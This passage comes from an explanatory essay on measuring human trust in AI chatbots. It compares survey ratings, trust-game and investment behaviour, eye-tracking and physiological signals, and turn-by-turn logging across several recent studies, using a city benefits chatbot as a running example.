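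Questions about behaviour have a similar problem. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), a poll that the industry group Washington AI Network ran with Morning Consult, found that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. Acting on an unchecked answer may be reckless when it concerns a dose of medicine but sensible when it recommends a film.

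The workplace results from Gillespie and colleagues come closest to evidence of over-reliance, because people reported a bad outcome as well as an attitude. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. But the survey doesn't show how often they made such mistakes or how many they would have made without AI, and employees can report only the mistakes they noticed.

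A city could learn more from a much smaller survey of its own residents if it asked about things its staff can check, such as what share of deadlines are correct or whether the server deletes questions.

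## Whether the different measures of trust agree

Suppose residents rate their trust in the benefits chatbot at 3 out of 5 in a survey, but staff find that residents act on nine out of ten of its answers. The rating alone would suggest that residents are wary of the chatbot, although their behaviour suggests that they follow it readily. Studies that measured the same people's trust in at least two ways can help staff interpret this mismatch.

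Two measures of trust can agree in different senses. They correlate if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and they respond alike if a change to the chatbot moves both in the same direction. For example, a new privacy notice might raise every resident's rating by one point without changing what anyone does. The correlation between ratings and behaviour would stay the same, even though the notice affected only the ratings.

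### Sending money to a chatbot

In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995, a player receives an endowment and chooses how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, because the player cannot make the partner return anything.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had people play one round with an AI. Each player received 100 points, which the researchers later converted into money, and the AI received three times whatever the player sent:

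final points = 100 − points sent + points returned

If a player sends 60 points, the AI receives 180. If the AI then returns half, the player ends with 130 points. If it returns nothing, the player ends with 40. On average, a player gains by sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives. A cautious player might send little even when expecting half back, so the amount sent depends on the player's attitude to risk as well as on trust.

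The experiment involved 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. Each person chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o, knowing that it was an AI. The versions differed in design (casual language, emojis, uneven reply speed, a human icon and a name) and manner (warmth, empathy and follow-up questions). Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot and played the game.

People rated the version with both changes as more human than the plainest version, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Across all six countries, however, neither trust ratings nor the points sent rose significantly. The average amounts sent to the two versions were almost identical, and a further test ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. People wrote more messages to the human-like version, so longer conversations did not indicate greater trust, and inferring trust from chat records may be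 misleading.

The countries differed, as the effects that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues highlight show.

| Country | Version with both changes seemed more human | Trust ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Rose | More engagement in the chat |
| Japan | No clear effect | Fell with the human-like design alone | None highlighted |
| Germany, United States | Yes | None highlighted | None highlighted |
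| Egypt, India | No clear effect | None highlighted | None highlighted |

Human-like features thus changed ratings in both Brazil and Japan, but changed behaviour only in Brazil, where they affected how people chatted. The researchers do not single out any country in which people sent the AI more or fewer points.

These national results are fragile. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. If the changes had no effect anywhere, about five comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. Each version also had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. The paper does not report how closely ratings and transfers correlated, so it shows whether the two measures responded alike to the changes but not whether individuals who gave higher trust ratings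 also sent more.

### Does it matter that an AI has no use for money?

An AI gives up nothing when it returns points, unlike a person, who could have spent them. A player who sends points to an AI may therefore be guessing how someone programmed it, without considering whether it is fair. The researchers told players that the AI wanted to maximise its own points and that nobody knew how it would decide. This created the missing conflict of interest, but an AI that only wants points has no reason to return any in a single round. A player who believed the instruction therefore had good reason to send nothing, however friendly the chat had been.

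The game is still meaningful despite this objection, because the player could lose real money and Lee and See's definition of trust requires the person who trusts to be vulnerable, whatever the other side wants. The objection is much stronger against comparing transfers to AI and human partners. People may send money to another person out of kindness, a motive that hardly applies to software, so a lower transfer to the AI need not mean less trust.

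Comparisons between versions of the same chatbot are safer because all players face the same odd partner, but that oddness can still hide an effect. If half the players ignored the chatbot's character when choosing an amount, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations among the others would shrink to 0.15 overall, small enough to count as negligible in the researchers' test. Asking players how many points they expect back would help separate their beliefs about the AI from their willingness to take risks.

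Even a perfect trust game would measure only whether people expect an agent to share fairly when it could keep everything, which is closer to moral trust than to performance trust. A resident who would send the benefits chatbot no money in the game might still be right to believe the deadlines it gives.

### Investing on a chatbot's advice

The objection about money is weaker in an investment task, where the AI only gives advice and never receives the stake. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, gave 132 students in Shanghai 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds. A chatbot called Tobi analysed digital artworks, and the students decided how many coins to invest on its advice. Research assistants secretly typed Tobi's lines from a script. Tobi called half of the students "friend" and spoke casually, while it called the other half "master" and spoke like a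 servant.

The researchers took three measures of trust: the number of coins invested (which they called behavioural trust), a rating from 0 to 10 after each result (affective trust), and a nine-item questionnaire at the end (cognitive trust). They had fixed the results in advance, with losses in rounds four and six.

| Measure | Friend | Servant | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins invested, round 1 | 76.0 | 65.7 | Yes |
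| Coins invested, round 2 | 82.4 | 69.2 | Yes |
| Rating after round 1 (0 to 10) | 7.25 | 7.55 | No |
| Rating after round 2 (0 to 10) | 7.76 | 7.87 | No |
| Fall in rating after the first loss | 1.53 | 2.58 | Yes |
| Final questionnaire (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.74 | No |

At first, the friendly manner affected what students did but not how much trust they reported. After the first loss, trust ratings fell further for the servant, but the cut in investment did not differ significantly between the two. A researcher with only one measure would have missed one of these effects.

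The measures also diverged over time. The average rating reached its lowest point, 5.5, after the second loss, but in the next round students raised their average investment from 74 to 79 coins. Mou and colleagues suggest that they went all in because it was the last round. The five most successful players also had a chance of an extra reward, which made gambling at the end more attractive. Investments therefore reflected strategy as well as trust, and ratings given straight after a result may have reflected pleasure or disappointment about the money.

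Neither coins nor ratings recovered significantly faster with the friend, so the paper's tests do not support its conclusion that friendship with an AI makes trust easier to repair. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so "friend" may have encouraged students to invest or "master" may have discouraged them. Either way, both versions performed equally well, so the extra coins in the first two rounds were a response to manner alone.

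### What eyes, skin and heart can show

Questionnaires interrupt people, and respondents may want to give a good impression. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that people produce without being asked.

| Signal | What the instrument records | What can change it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest (fixations) and how they jump (saccades) | Layout, difficult wording, curiosity |
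| Pupil diameter | The width of the pupil | Light, mental effort |
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current passes through the skin, which rises with sweating | Heat, worry, surprise |
| Heart rate and its variability | The time between heartbeats | Stress, movement, breathing |

A common measure of heart rate variability is RMSSD, the square root of the average squared difference between successive heartbeat intervals. If four intervals last 800, 850, 810 and 860 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −40 and 50, and RMSSD is √((2,500 + 1,600 + 2,500) ÷ 3) ≈ 47 milliseconds. Higher values usually go with lower arousal, meaning the body is less alert or stressed.

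Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), not the team behind the HAITS questionnaire, used all of these signals in a study of health information. In their laboratory, 40 people each read 12 answers to health questions, half written by medical professionals and half by GPT-4. The researchers labelled each answer as coming from "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence" regardless of who had written it, and participants rated their trust in each answer.

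Participants rated GPT-4's answers higher than the professionals' (3.85 against 3.62 out of 5). But they also rated answers higher when they were labelled as human than when they were labelled as AI (3.80 against 3.67). An online survey of 142 people found the same pattern. Accurately labelling GPT-4's answers as AI would therefore have lowered trust in the answers that readers otherwise preferred.

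The bodily signals did not reproduce these results. None of the heart, skin conductance or skin temperature measures correlated significantly with rated trust. Skin temperature was higher for GPT-4's answers, which people trusted more, but also for answers with an AI label, which people trusted less. The paper first interprets higher skin temperature as greater arousal and later as lower arousal. For both reasons, skin temperature cannot serve as a measure of trust.

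Even the link between the bodily signals and the labels is uncertain. The researchers ran 18 tests on these signals without correcting for the number of tests, and three were significant, with p-values between 0.022 and 0.029. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, and none of the three would remain significant after the standard correction.

Gaze was more closely related to the ratings. People who trusted an answer more tended to look longer at its label, and their pupils were wider while they did so. Those who trusted it less moved their eyes more around the rating questions. A statistical model using only gaze data could sort ratings into high and low with 73% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding the bodily signals did not improve this accuracy but did help predict exact scores. These predictions may have worked partly because the eye tracker also recorded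 people while they chose their ratings.

### Looking longer at a label

*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment on AI disclosure that combined eye-tracking with ratings. The participants were 60 students at a high school in a county town in Henan, China. Each student viewed six replies by AI bots to social media posts and six news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw simple labels, and the third saw more detailed labels, which for news images included a request to judge the picture carefully.

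| | Bot replies | News images |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewing time, no label | 1.70 seconds | 2.52 seconds |
| Average viewing time, simple label | 1.35 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Effect of the simple label on rated trust | Rose | Fell |

With bot replies, the simple label reduced total viewing time by 21% and raised trust, while with news images it increased viewing time by 12% and reduced trust. Chen and colleagues write that simple disclosure increased attention in both cases. For the bots, they mean that students who saw the simple label paid more attention to particular parts of the screen, such as the account details, relative to the size of those parts, even though total viewing time fell.

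Interviews with the students help explain the difference in trust. In conversation, they often saw the label as a sign of openness, which reduced their uncertainty, but in news they saw it as a warning. An eye tracker could record that a student looked at the words "AI-generated", but not how the student interpreted them. The groups were small, with 54 usable questionnaires in total, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

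Trust is an attitude towards a particular agent, but attention and arousal have no such direction. A resident may stare at the deadline because she finds it suspicious, because she is memorising it, or because the sentence is badly written. Her heart may race because she fears losing her home, although she believes every word. A sensor on her finger cannot show what she is reacting to.

Eye-tracking is more useful for an earlier step, checking whether people notice a cue. According to Schlicker and colleagues, a cue cannot inform people unless they detect it. If hardly any residents look at the privacy notice, an unchanged trust rating is no evidence about the notice's wording. A tracker can establish this better than a questionnaire, because people may not remember what they looked at.

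### How closely ratings match advice-taking

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on ratings and reliance. In the study, 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw grades and background data for 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student, and was wrong about four of them. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately (the one-step workflow). The others gave their own answer before seeing it and could then change their answer (the two-step workflow). All participants rated their trust at the end.

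The researchers calculated each person's agreement rate with the AI and, in the two-step group, the switch rate.

| Pair of measures | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust and agreement | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 6% |
| Rated trust and switching | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 6% |
| Agreement and switching | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 | 49% |

The last column is the squared correlation. How much people say they trust the AI explains only about 6% of the variation in how often they follow it. The two behavioural measures correlate much more strongly with each other, although someone whose first answers match the AI's can agree with it often without ever switching.

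Random error makes correlations like these look weaker than they are. The usual correction is based on this relation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9 and the agreement rate, which is based on 15 decisions, had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.25 would imply a true correlation of about 0.37. These reliabilities are illustrative, but even at 0.37, ratings and reliance would be far from equivalent. A single transfer in a trust game is probably an even noisier measure of a person than 15 decisions.

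Trust ratings and reliance also responded to different things. People who felt they knew the subject gave higher trust ratings but did not rely on the AI more. The two-step workflow, in which people answered before seeing the AI's prediction, left average ratings unchanged but raised the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6. This surprised Spillner and colleagues, because in earlier research answering first had protected people from wrong advice. The finding needs to be replicated, since the predictions came from a simulated decision aid, not a chatbot, and the answers had no real consequences. But most advice-taking experiments use a two-step workflow, which may itself change how much people rely on the advice.

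The workflow can also change the apparent effect of a cue. In the one-step workflow, people who saw explanations for the AI's predictions rated their trust lower than people who did not (3.09 against 3.25 out of 5). In the two-step workflow, those who saw explanations rated it higher (3.34 against 3.20). Results from people who had to answer first may therefore not apply to a city whose residents see the chatbot's answer immediately.

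### Asking about trust, and liking AI

Combining ratings with behaviour would be risky if answering questions about trust changed what people did next. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Questioning trust in AI research*, a Lübeck experiment in which 149 people classified patterns of geometric shapes with an AI's help. They varied the timing and length of a trust questionnaire. Neither affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took.

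This is reassuring but not conclusive, because with about 75 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.46 standard deviations. Correlations between rated trust and dependence on the AI were again "notably low". People's dependence on the AI matched what the researchers had told them about its reliability. Schrills and colleagues therefore question whether trust is a good general predictor of dependence. The result suggests that designers may be able to change behaviour with a specific statement about accuracy, even when a trust score hardly predicts that behaviour.

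General attitudes can still matter when people decide whether to resist advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated, using guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from humans and was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in humans made no such difference among those who believed it came from humans.

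Such guidance was no more accurate than a coin toss, so a favourable attitude plausibly did harm by making people more willing to follow it. The contrast with human guidance is less clear, because Pearson and colleagues measured general attitudes to AI but a tendency to trust people. Neither measure is a rating of the particular advisor, and the attitudes were not randomly assigned.

On moral questions, trust ratings can understate an AI's influence. In the cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but both swayed them about equally. They may have rejected machines as moral authorities and still found a particular suggestion persuasive. A city that wants to know whether its chatbot sways residents' moral decisions would have to observe those decisions.

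### Recording both sides turn by turn

Most of these studies compare averages at the end of a session, but a resident can gain and lose trust several times in one conversation. In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot, also called CRiDiT, that estimates at each turn both how much the user trusts it and how trustworthy it is. They tried it in hiring, financial and legal scenarios, with 144 recorded steps in 15 sessions.

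Ding and colleagues estimate the user's trust from whether the user accepts or rejects the chatbot's output and from the user's ratings, including how reliable and predictable the system seems. Acceptance has an effective weight of about 0.85 and the ratings about 0.15. They leave out heart rate because it reflects stress and not necessarily trust.

The estimate of the system's trustworthiness comes from events such as failures or corrections. A human observer records each event, decides whether it is positive or negative, and gives it a severity from 0 to 1. The software then divides one unit of belief between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". For a negative event of the highest severity, taken alone, the shares are 0.054, 0.504 and 0.442. Half of the undecided share counts towards trustworthiness:

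trustworthiness = 0.054 + 0.442 ÷ 2 = 0.275

If the user's estimated trust were 0.80, the gap would be 0.525. With a threshold of, say, 0.2, CRiDiT would classify the user as trusting too much, display a warning, and send the language model an instruction intended to correct the problem. It would classify a gap below −0.2 as too little trust.

This design is useful because it records what happened before trust changed. If a resident began rejecting answers immediately after the chatbot gave a wrong date, staff could see the connection, which would be less clear from a questionnaire at the end. Running the system also revealed faults that were not apparent in the plan. Its estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task. Thresholds meant to make it more sensitive when stakes were high did not have that effect. The plan called for explanations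 when users trusted the system too much, but the logs supported using corrections, which narrowed the gap in all six cases observed.

Six cases are far too few to establish that corrections work. The gap also does not directly measure miscalibration, because the trustworthiness estimate depends on an observer's judgement of events and does not measure the quality of the answers. If the observer misses an error, CRiDiT can classify a user who trusts a wrong answer as well calibrated.

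Combining acceptance and ratings also hides the disagreement other studies have found between them. A resident who distrusts the chatbot but follows it because the service counter has closed would accept most answers and give low ratings. With these weights, CRiDiT would probably estimate that she trusts it. Ding and colleagues make a related point about their own design, concluding that calibration should operate on the underlying evidence rather than the difference between two summary numbers. The city would learn more from a log that kept acceptance, ratings and verified errors in separate columns.

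### Choosing a combination

Because the measures disagree, a researcher has to start with the research question and choose measures suited to answering it. The table lists combinations of measures for the benefits chatbot.

| Question | Combination of measures | What one measure alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did residents notice the privacy notice, and what did they conclude? | Eye-tracking, then a question about what the notice promises | Gaze cannot show what they understood; a wrong answer cannot show whether they saw it |
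| Did the notice change moral trust only? | Separate ratings of honesty and reliability, with and without the notice | An overall rating can hide opposite changes |
| Does a source link help residents resist wrong deadlines? | First and final answers, the correct answers, and a record of who opened the link | Agreement alone cannot separate good advice-taking from over-reliance |
| Do residents expect fair treatment when the system could take advantage? | A choice with something at stake, and a question about the outcome they expect | The choice alone mixes trust with appetite for risk |
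| Does trust follow the chatbot's errors over time? | Short ratings during the conversation, accepted answers, and answers checked by staff | Ratings at the end can reflect only the latest result |

Judging whether trust is deserved requires comparing ratings and behaviour with correct answers or verified conduct. Ratings and behaviour can agree perfectly and both be too high, as they would be for anyone who trusted and followed the always-wrong advisor in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

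When ratings and behaviour differ, the direction of the difference suggests what to investigate next. If residents rate the chatbot low but follow it, staff should find out whether they have any alternative. If residents rate it highly but ignore its answers, they may already know the rules, or they may like the chatbot's manner without believing the deadlines it gives. A short interview can distinguish these explanations and costs much less than another set of sensors.
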